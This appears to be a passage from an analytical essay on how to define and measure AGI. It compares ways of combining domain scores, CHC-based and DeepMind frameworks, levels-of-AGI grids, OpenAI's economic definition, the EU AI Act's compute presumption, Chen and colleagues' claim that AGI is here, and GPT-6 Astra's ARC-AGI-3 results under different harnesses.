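| R | 100 in nine, 10 in one | 91 | 79 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, allows full compensation because ten extra points in any domain raise it by the same amount. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes it zero, so Q scores zero despite its five perfect scores. The minimum is the score in the weakest domain.

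P and Q tie on the first rule, and P wins on the other two. Q wins if the assessor instead counts the domains in which a system scores at least 60, because Q has five and P has none. If she lowers the pass mark to 50, P wins with ten domains to Q's five.

Requiring a pass in every domain means comparing a system's lowest score with the pass mark. This formalizes the demand that a system be fully general across these ten domains before anything else about it counts. With a pass mark of 50, P qualifies and R does not, although R is twice as good as P in nine of the ten domains. Anyone who finds that result absurd already accepts that strength in some domains can compensate, to some extent, for weakness in another.

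The choice of rule is easier if we know how the scores relate to the work. Suppose each score is the percentage of tasks at which the system succeeds. If every job draws on one domain, picked at random, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the system completes, and P and Q are equally useful. If every job needs one step in each domain, a single failure ruins it, and failures are independent, the share of jobs completed is the product of the scores. P then completes about one job in a thousand, R one in ten, and Q none. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product. The minimum suits something like an assembly line, which can't run faster than its slowest station. Someone who can buy two systems may prefer Q, because a second specialist could cover its five missing domains, while two systems like P would still be mediocre at everything.

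### Ten human abilities at ten points each

A well-known attempt to put a number on AGI uses the plain average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts its ten domains from the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a detailed version of the hierarchy of abilities under the general factor, which psychologists built from about a century of test scores. It leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

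Most of the tests are easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an examiner might ask the system to summarize the ending of a draft novel it saw yesterday, or to recall an address she mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. As a result, two graders may give the same system different total scores.

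| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage is the only domain in which both models score zero. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze these models after training, so a model starts each session afresh. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but think storage needs a breakthrough.

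In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later systems have no official score. Khoja, who worked on the definition, put the chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident of this. A system scoring above 95 could not have a zero in any domain, since that would cap its total at 90, but it could have full marks in nine domains and only a little over half marks for memory.

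The definition requires a score of 100, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. Below 100, where both published scores lie, the total is an average, so strength in one domain can fully offset weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia because it scored zero for storage, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, which is a better argument for using the lowest domain score than for the average they chose.

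### Varying the strictness of the rule

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes up this problem. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate competence in all the essential domains, and that an average can conceal the absence of one. Instead of replacing the average with one stricter rule, he uses a whole family of them, the generalized means:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

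Here the s's are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* sets the strictness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and when *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. When *p* is 0.5, the assessor averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The square roots of Q's scores are five 10s and five 0s, which average 5, so Q scores 25. P scores 50, as it does for every *p*.

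To get a single number, Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. P then scores 50, Q about 12 and R about 77. The lower limit matters because M(p) is higher for P than for R only when *p* is below about −1.1, just outside this range. Someone who thinks one very weak domain should give a system a low score would choose a lower limit.

Fourati applies the method to Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores, although he gives GPT-5 a total of 58 where their paper gives 57.

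| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16, although one of its scores is zero, which would normally make the mean 0. The mean is positive because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works when *p* is negative. If he had made that number a hundred times smaller, the mean would have been about 10, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from the 16. His combined score depends less on the replacement, and would fall only from 24 to about 22 without it.

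Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent for storage. The arithmetic mean rises from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. He takes this as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest faculties can greatly increase coherence. But the formula guarantees the jump. If GPT-5 had scored zero for speed and done well at storage, a small gain in speed would have had the same effect. The formula assumes that every domain on the list is essential. Whether speed is essential is a question about minds, and it can't be settled with a formula.

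As outside support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzle test, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. A harder or easier set would have matched a different *p*.

A second set of data shows more clearly that strict rules magnify small differences between very low scores, even though those differences may be due to luck. Fourati takes the results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report. GPT-5.1 is slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the arithmetic mean, 58 to about 56.5, but Claude is ahead by the harmonic mean, 17 to 11. The reversal comes mostly from two tests. GPT-5.1 has a real weakness in understanding screenshots, where it scored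 only 3.5 percent to Claude's 36.2. But on a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 percent and Claude 1.6, and a score of 2.3 there would have been enough for GPT-5.1 to match Claude's harmonic mean.

They also depend on how finely the assessor divides the domains. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing combines full marks for transcribing speech with zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and tasks such as telling whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". Fourati calculates that if we used the geometric mean inside this domain too, the score would fall from 60 percent to nearly zero. Each of System P's 50s might likewise be the average of a perfect score on half the tasks and a zero on the rest. If we divide domains finely enough, every system and every person has a zero somewhere. A plain average avoids this problem as long as the parts of a divided domain add up to its original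 weight. So anyone who requires a pass in every domain has to defend the list of domains as well as the rule.

### Weights and persistence

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) proposes changing the weights and adding tests of whether competences last. This homeostatic proposal takes its name from the philosophy of biology, where a homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for instance, share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction. Reynolds thinks general intelligence similarly consists of abilities plus the mechanisms that maintain them when conditions change, so a single round of tests can't establish it.

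He bases the weights mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people, and partly on a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. In his example, reasoning gets 14 percent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and literacy 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6. On these weights, GPT-4's total would rise from 27 to about 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to about 64.

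That result is strange, because Reynolds's first objection to equal weights was that they make a missing memory count as no worse than slowness. He thinks a system that can't retain anything lacks part of what constitutes general intelligence, yet his example gives storage less weight than Hendrycks and colleagues do, and hardly more than speed. Part of the problem is that the weights come from the general factor, which reflects only differences among people and so may give little weight to an ability that almost everyone has, such as forming lasting memories.

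His tests of persistence deal with missing memory much better. There are three.

For *durable learning*, examiners teach the system new material, check that it has learned it, and test it again without tools in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The score is the average share of the material it retains.

For *error decay*, the system gets up to five attempts at a hard task, with brief feedback after each. If its error rate falls from 80 to 20 percent, its improvement is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Reynolds reduces this figure if the system gets worse between some attempts.

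For *profile stability*, examiners repeat the ten-domain test under changed conditions, perhaps after a delay or with reworded questions, and calculate the correlation *r* between the old and new profiles. The score is (1 + r) ÷ 2. A system whose scores all halve keeps a perfect correlation, so Reynolds reports the drop in level separately. He does not mention that the correlation is undefined when all the scores in a profile are equal, so System P, the most balanced system in the earlier example, couldn't get a score.

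Reynolds combines the three results with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give just under 0.55, where an ordinary average would give 0.67. A system that retained nothing would score near zero, whatever weight storage had in the main score. He therefore allows full compensation among abilities but much less among the mechanisms that maintain them. This seems sensible, because a system that is poor at music can still be useful for mathematics, but one that loses everything overnight has to start again in every domain.

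The figures in the proposal are illustrations, not results for real models. Reynolds expects that, among systems with nearly equal totals, the more stable ones will do better in actual use within six months, for example at long tasks. If they don't, he accepts that the stability scores add no information beyond the totals.

### Whether human categories fit machines

All three proposals apply CHC categories to AI, but there is good reason to doubt that they fit. The categories come from factor analysis of differences among people, which would miss an ability that all adults had to the same degree. A machine might lack that ability entirely. Reynolds's weights may undervalue memory for the same reason. *a bad definition of agi*, a forum post about the definition, complains that language models lack something that most humans have and nobody has managed to specify. The complaint is vague, but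 the CHC list could easily have a gap of that kind.

A test can also measure different things in people and machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they get the puzzles as text instead of pictures. A low score on the pictures then reflects poor vision more than poor reasoning, and a grader who treated it as a measure of reasoning would deduct points in the wrong domain.

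In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both they and Hendrycks and colleagues drew on research into human minds to produce a list of ten, but the DeepMind list includes attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, where the other has mathematics, literacy and speed.

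The best reply is that if the question is whether a machine can match an educated adult, an adult's abilities are the right ones to list, however the machine works inside. The choice of standard can also decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that a definition based on task performance supported the claim but the CHC-based one did not. Listing an adult's abilities works for claims about human-level breadth, but a score of 57 percent is not an amount of intelligence, because a system would get no points for superb abilities that no human has.

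Burnell and colleagues show what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms at each faculty, without combining the results into a total. But they also hold that lagging behind humans in even one faculty shows that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence, which is the strict rule again. How strict it is depends on what lagging means. Suppose it means scoring below the human median, that scores follow a bell curve, and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5. Then only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. A standard that ten out of eleven adults would fail is a poor measure of ordinary human generality. The pass mark for each faculty would have to be much lower, perhaps low enough for most adults to pass all ten.

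### Whose weights?

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that weighting the domains equally is one choice among many and say they chose it to emphasize breadth. The weights within domains are still very unequal. Planning a two-week trip under several constraints falls under a skill worth 1 point, the same weight as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy and Metaphors with the Minimal Cognitive Grid* (2026) also builds a generality score from CHC theory, but it gives half the weight to a category for the senses and movement. A system with perfect reasoning, language and mathematics but no sensorimotor ability would therefore get half marks. Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct anything for its inability to move.

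Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that no set of weights is correct therefore applies to these totals, but some comparisons hold under any weights. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so none of the means in this section can rank it lower. Claims about a single system can still depend on the weights. GPT-5's profile contains both a zero and perfect scores, so extreme enough weights could put its total anywhere from 0 to 100. In practice, nobody would defend most of those weights, and Reynolds's move the total by only seven points. He recommends publishing the equal-weight score together with the range that other defensible weights produce, so that readers can see whether a claim such as "more than halfway to AGI" depends on the weights. The score also depends on the rule for combining domain scores, since Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a 24 even with equal weights.

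### Memory that comes from outside

A different objection to the zero for storage is that developers can supply what a model lacks, by letting it search a database of earlier conversations or feeding it long stretches of past text. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that ChatGPT already has a form of memory, so it is debatable whether memory is missing.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. These objections concern how well the workarounds perform, not the use of parts outside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that a future memory might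 be a separate module attached to the model.

Outside help can greatly raise a model's score. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, when run with the testers' software. With OpenAI's software, which improved its memory, it scored 99.9 percent. Forrester adds that what Astra learned disappeared at the end of the run, so this help would not have earned it any points for remembering a conversation from the day before.

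Reynolds proposes separating real extensions from contortions by weakening a tool and then removing it. In his invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80 to 45 to 20, while another's falls from 80 to 70 to 65. He counts the tool as a contortion in the first case and as legitimate help in the second. The test shows how much a system depends on a tool, which is useful to know if the tool sometimes fails, but it doesn't show whether the tool is part of the system. A person who loses the brain tissue that forms new memories also does far worse on memory tests, but that doesn't make her earlier memory a contortion.

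Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when she picks up a calculator, and that a history test taken with a search engine measures searching instead of memory. They want the people the system is compared with to have the same tools.

If competence means reliable success under normal conditions, a memory store should count only if it already comes with the system in normal use and works for the weeks that the job takes, not if someone could build it later. Todd similarly argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that we don't have AGI until someone has built the scaffolding, the extra software that might turn a model into a capable agent. An assessor can also publish two profiles, one with the store and one without. If she averages the scores, the two totals will be close,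 since storage is worth at most ten points. If she requires every domain to pass, the decision about the store may determine the verdict.

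## What the dispute implies for defining AGI and for claims that it exists

Whether a claim that AGI exists is true depends on what counts as part of the system, how its scores were combined, and how much breadth the definition requires. Definitions differ greatly in the breadth they require. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one on which AGI must do everything the human mind can do, and do it better than the smartest humans, so a system that fell short at a single task, such as writing sonnets, would not qualify.

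Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took almost the opposite view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023). They argued that language models already had generality, the property that matters, whatever their faults. They compared these models to ENIAC, built in 1945, which people recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though today's machines are far faster and more reliable.

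The comparison with ENIAC is of limited help. ENIAC could be programmed to do any calculation that fitted into its memory, so its users could make up for its slowness by waiting. Waiting does not help in the same way when a language model gives a wrong answer, and a model can attempt tasks on almost any topic while being competent at few of them.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues make a similar objection in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They agree that generality is crucial, but think it isn't enough if a model's code or mathematics isn't reliably correct. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig credit language models with the most important parts of AGI while admitting that the models are weak at arithmetic and at keeping to facts. Doing so ranks translation and coding above arithmetic without giving a reason.

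### Performance and breadth in a grid

Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, rate performance and generality separately in a grid. The rows are levels of performance compared with people, and the columns are narrow and general. They call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the grid date from 2023.

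| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | calculator software | people doing small tasks online for a computer program |
| 1, Emerging | at least equal to an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri | none yet |
| 3, Expert | top 10 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | top 1 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
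| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet (superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. They can therefore give Deep Blue a high rank without deciding whether it was intelligent, and they could even give one to Block's machine, which answers from stored replies.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs but Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what many people had meant by "AGI".

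The paper does not specify what share of tasks counts as "most", and a system's rating can depend on that share. Suppose there are 100 tasks. System A matches the median skilled adult on 95 of them and an unskilled person on the rest. System B is in the top 1 percent on 60 and matches an unskilled person on the other 40. If "most" means more than half, A is Competent AGI and B is Exceptional AGI. If it means at least 90 percent, A is still Competent AGI, but B drops to Emerging AGI.

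Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a system must master to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. Yet they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it is not AGI at a given level. Both statements can be true only if the failures add up to more than the permitted share, so a single mistake would not be enough.

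The comparison with skilled adults sets a higher standard than the word "competent" suggests. On each task, the system is judged only against people who have the relevant skill, so its English is compared with that of fluent speakers and its tax advice presumably with that of tax advisers. Hardly anyone matches the median skilled adult in law, accounting, programming and Finnish at once, so a Competent AGI would have much more breadth than a normal person.

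The grid also has no list of tasks. Scientific American pointed out that it sets no number of tasks that separates a narrow system from a general one, and Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks still required research. Burnell and colleagues designed their list of human faculties partly to fill this gap, after finding that existing efforts did not cover the full range of human cognition.

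### Grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is a matter of degree. This is a fair criticism of Morris and colleagues' grid, which has six levels of performance but only two columns for breadth. It is less fair to the accompanying text, where they define generality as a range of tasks and accept that physical abilities would add to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality, with a zero for anything that can't perform a task in any domain.

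| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | master one task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | master a set of closely related tasks | a Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | succeed in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | do every human cognitive task | |

This is an improvement, since AlphaGo and a self-driving car are no longer in the same column. But the steps are very uneven. If there were 100 domains, G.3 would cover everything from a handful up to 50, and G.4 everything from 51 to 99. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer.

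The standard of performance also changes between grades, since a system has to *master* tasks for the first two but only operate successfully for the next two. ChatGPT-3.5 thus ranks above AlphaGo in generality without having mastered anything. The grades partly mix breadth with ability, which the grid was meant to avoid. An assessor would do better to fix one standard of performance and then count the domains in which a system meets it.

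The Waymo car's generality rating depends on where one draws the boundaries between domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as one bundle of related tasks. Someone who counted reading gestures, judging water depth and predicting what children will do as separate domains might rate the same car G.3.

Generality is one of four properties in their scheme, along with autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of the system's goals. The self-driving car is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on the other three because it acts in the physical world with little supervision. A regulator who considered only generality would worry more about the chatbot than the car.

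### Breadth as a share of the economy

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without listing domains. Employers have already decided which tasks are worth paying for, so the definition seems to determine both which tasks count and how much each one counts.

It is still unclear whether "most" refers to the value of the work or the number of kinds of work. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, and three of them produce 60 percent of the value. A system that outperforms people at only those three would meet the definition if "most" is measured by value, but not if it is measured by kinds of work. Measured by value, a system could therefore be AGI even if it were very bad at the other seven kinds.

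The system itself can also change the weights. If, in the same example, competition among providers cuts the price of the three automated kinds of work to a quarter and nothing else changes, their value falls from 60 units to 15, while the other seven kinds still produce 40. The system now does 15 ÷ 55, or about 27 percent, of the work by value. It no longer counts as AGI because its work has become cheaper, even though it is as competent as before. OpenAI could avoid this by valuing work at prices from a set date before the system arrived, but the charter doesn't do that.

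Morris and colleagues see the reference to economic value as a useful yardstick, but one that may miss parts of intelligence with no clear price, such as artistic or emotional abilities. They also worry that a system might have to be in use before anyone could say it met the definition, even though law or ethics might keep an able system out of some jobs. They prefer to ask what a system could do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the more basic objection that the definition assumes unpaid work matters less.

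The economic approach can drop the requirement of breadth altogether. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. He was interested in complex tasks in the open world, but a program that traded in a single market might pass with some luck.

### Whether Bostrom's superintelligence has to be general

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), departs from the usual emphasis on generality by denying that human-level intelligence or superintelligence requires "general" intelligence.

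This is hard to reconcile, as a claim about breadth, with what Bostrom wrote. His book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". He excludes chess programs because they are smart only at chess. He allows for a superintelligence in one domain, such as engineering, but unless he mentions such a restriction, he means a system with superhuman general intelligence. His 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote, already required the intellect to beat the best human brains in "practically every field", including social skills.

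Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more convincing when they add that Bostrom is agnostic about the structure of the abilities behind the performance. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* summarizes one form of superintelligence he describes, made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across "many very general domains" vastly exceeds that of anything existing today. Each member could be a specialist. Bostrom requires the whole to succeed across many domains, but he doesn't require that success to come from a single general ability.

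The disagreement depends on an ambiguity in "general intelligence", which can mean broad success or a particular ability that explains broad success. Someone who agrees with Shannon Vallor that no such ability exists could still, without contradiction, predict a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### A law that presumes generality

Definitions matter more when they have legal consequences. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of AGI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of AGI, and imposes duties, such as keeping technical documentation, on companies that provide them. To meet the Act's definition, a model must show "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a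 variety of other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Taken literally, this would require testing a model on many tasks before knowing whether the duties apply. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate either language, or images or video from text. The Act's preamble had already made a similar presumption about models that have at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on a large amount of data.

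By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold of 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 170 billion. The law presumes the same thing about a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on much less, although their competences could differ considerably.

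The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that can do little besides transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it produces text and took 10^24 operations to train. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has the generality and competence that the Act requires. Models built to play chess or predict the weather don't meet the criterion however much computation they use, because they don't produce the listed kinds of output.

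The presumption assigns generality without first testing for the competences that would normally be the evidence for it. That would be a mistake in an argument about what intelligence is, but it is practical for regulation. A company needs to know its duties before it releases a model, and it can estimate its training computation much more easily than it can test thousands of tasks. Exempting a narrow system, such as the chess model, from these particular duties does not imply that its successes are not real.

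The shortcut relies on a correlation between computation and breadth that new training methods could weaken. It also can't identify every dangerous model. A model that only designed proteins would probably fall outside the category, even if it could help someone make a toxin. Other laws might cover such a model, but its exclusion is a good reason for regulators to examine some domains separately.

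### Chen and colleagues' claim that AGI is already here

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition, that a system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Aguilera Briones warns that phrases like this leave open which humans, which tasks and what conditions we mean. Chen and colleagues' case depends heavily on which humans and tasks are chosen.

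Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, reports that it requires both breadth and depth. A system must have abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and perform strongly within them. It does not have to be perfect, master every task, work like a brain or exceed human ability. No individual person is perfect or universal, and the article argues that it is unfair to demand more of machines.

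Chen and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence, in order of increasing strength. The weakest is adequate conversation. In a March 2025 test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Stronger evidence includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The strongest would be revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have produced the first two kinds of evidence, and that few humans ever produce the third. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

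This is a good reply to critics who treat every mistake as proof that a system is not general. It also makes the comparison explicit. Anyone who requires competence at every computable task, or at everything that any human can do, must also deny that any individual person has general intelligence. In a comment reproduced by Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody has it. LeCun would reject this assumption, but it is reasonable in an article about whether machines match us.

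Tim Maudlin, one of several other philosophers who responded in the same discussion, objected that the definition fails at once because a lookup table like Block's could satisfy it. Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people by their behavior without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replied that we already know other people have human brains. He compared this to judging whether fruit in a grocery store is real. A glance is normally enough, but it would not be if we knew that somebody had spent years making convincing imitations.

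Maudlin is right that background knowledge affects what behavior can show. However, he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about. Applying the lesson of the lookup table to language models requires showing that they succeed in a similar way, and their relatively small size counts against the idea that they merely store replies.

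Daniel Story thought Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI during their article. They start from the tasks that humans can do, but when critics object that a system without a body can't do some of these, they call the objection anthropocentric. They point out that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Story answered that the alien might be intelligent and still not have AGI as they had defined it. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving one's limbs isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for the exception. Either reply would work, but they would then have to say which other human abilities they are willing to leave out.

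Will Conner made a similar complaint about their examples. He thinks it plausible that anything with general intelligence must be able to transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues reply to worries about goals by comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would certainly count as intelligent, but, as Conner says of the alien, the example doesn't support calling it generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds another slip, from "general intelligence" to "AGI". That matters to readers who associate AGI with OpenAI's charter, because an oracle could be brilliant and still unable to run an office unprompted.

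Another problem with the appeal to human weaknesses is that each example involves the loss of only one ability, and general intelligence might not survive the loss of all of them together. Hawking had general intelligence without being able to move much, and people with false memories have it despite some confident errors. David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and observes that these patients can still be generally intelligent. A person can manage without sight, without hearing, or without forming new memories, but someone who lacked all three abilities could do far fewer things.

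Chen and colleagues could answer that language models make up for their gaps with knowledge and speed that no human has. This may be true, but it assumes that strengths can compensate for weaknesses, as they do in a plain average. If a system must instead reach some minimum in every important faculty, the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion. GPT-5 would then fail because Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a zero for long-term memory storage, and olympiad medals won by its successors would not change that result.

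Critics also point out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, as Chollet holds, the faster learner is more intelligent, and the reply shows only that Chen and colleagues define intelligence differently.

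Their verdict therefore follows if generality means doing roughly as wide a range of cognitive tasks as one person does, and if unusual strengths can offset unusual gaps. It doesn't follow under the standard of Morris and colleagues, which requires matching skilled adults in most domains; matching an educated individual in several is not enough. It also doesn't follow from the definition in OpenAI's charter. Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim against several kinds of definition and found that the economic kind couldn't settle it without evidence that the systems could replace workers.

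### GPT-6 Astra and the unfamiliar games

Chen and colleagues had treated the ability to learn as inessential. A month after the *Nature* article, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests that ability. The foundation, which Chollet helped start, had previously used puzzles with worked examples. The new test consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and use what she has learned at later levels. People can solve all the games.

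The score measures whether a system completes the games and how efficiently it plays compared with people. A score of 100 percent means it completes every game in about as few actions as people need, so a lower score may reflect wasted moves as well as unfinished games. The foundation reported that the best model at the time of release scored 0.5 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores from the same day in September 2026, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, differed because they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its chosen actions back. A long game produces a lot of information, and the harness affects how much of it the model can still use when it chooses an action. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing this information.

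ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models, because otherwise one model might win only by having better software around it. The higher figure is a better measure of what OpenAI's product can do, provided that the product normally includes the same features. The difference between the two scores does not show progress over time, and Astra's 99.9 percent is not comparable with another model's result on the standard harness.

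The extra software may also affect what the success shows about learning. If OpenAI's features only help Astra remember what it has already tried, they are like a notebook, and a person with a notebook still has to work out the game. If they contained hints about how such games usually work, they would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition, and Astra would deserve less credit for learning. They are described as features for managing context, which suggests they are like a notebook, but an outsider would have to inspect them to be sure.

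The research firm Forrester announced in the title of its report that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Chollet had explained such caution in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did well on the original ARC puzzles. He wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI, partly because o3 still failed some very easy tasks. In his view, we will know that AGI exists when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

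By Chollet's standard, no fixed test can establish AGI, because somebody may think of a new easy task tomorrow. A high score removes one piece of evidence against a system's generality. Morris and colleagues similarly ask for a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, but they would eventually ignore failures too odd to matter in practice. Chollet's standard seems too strict without a similar allowance. Recognizing faces is easy for most people and very hard for some, but nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence.

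To conclude that Astra's result establishes AGI, one must assume that generality is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, and that learning these games is good evidence of learning in other domains. The second assumption is much more doubtful. The games are small, and players can try things with little risk and soon see what their actions do. A new employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was sensible, and can't start over. Astra may also be good at learning in such situations, but the games don't test that.

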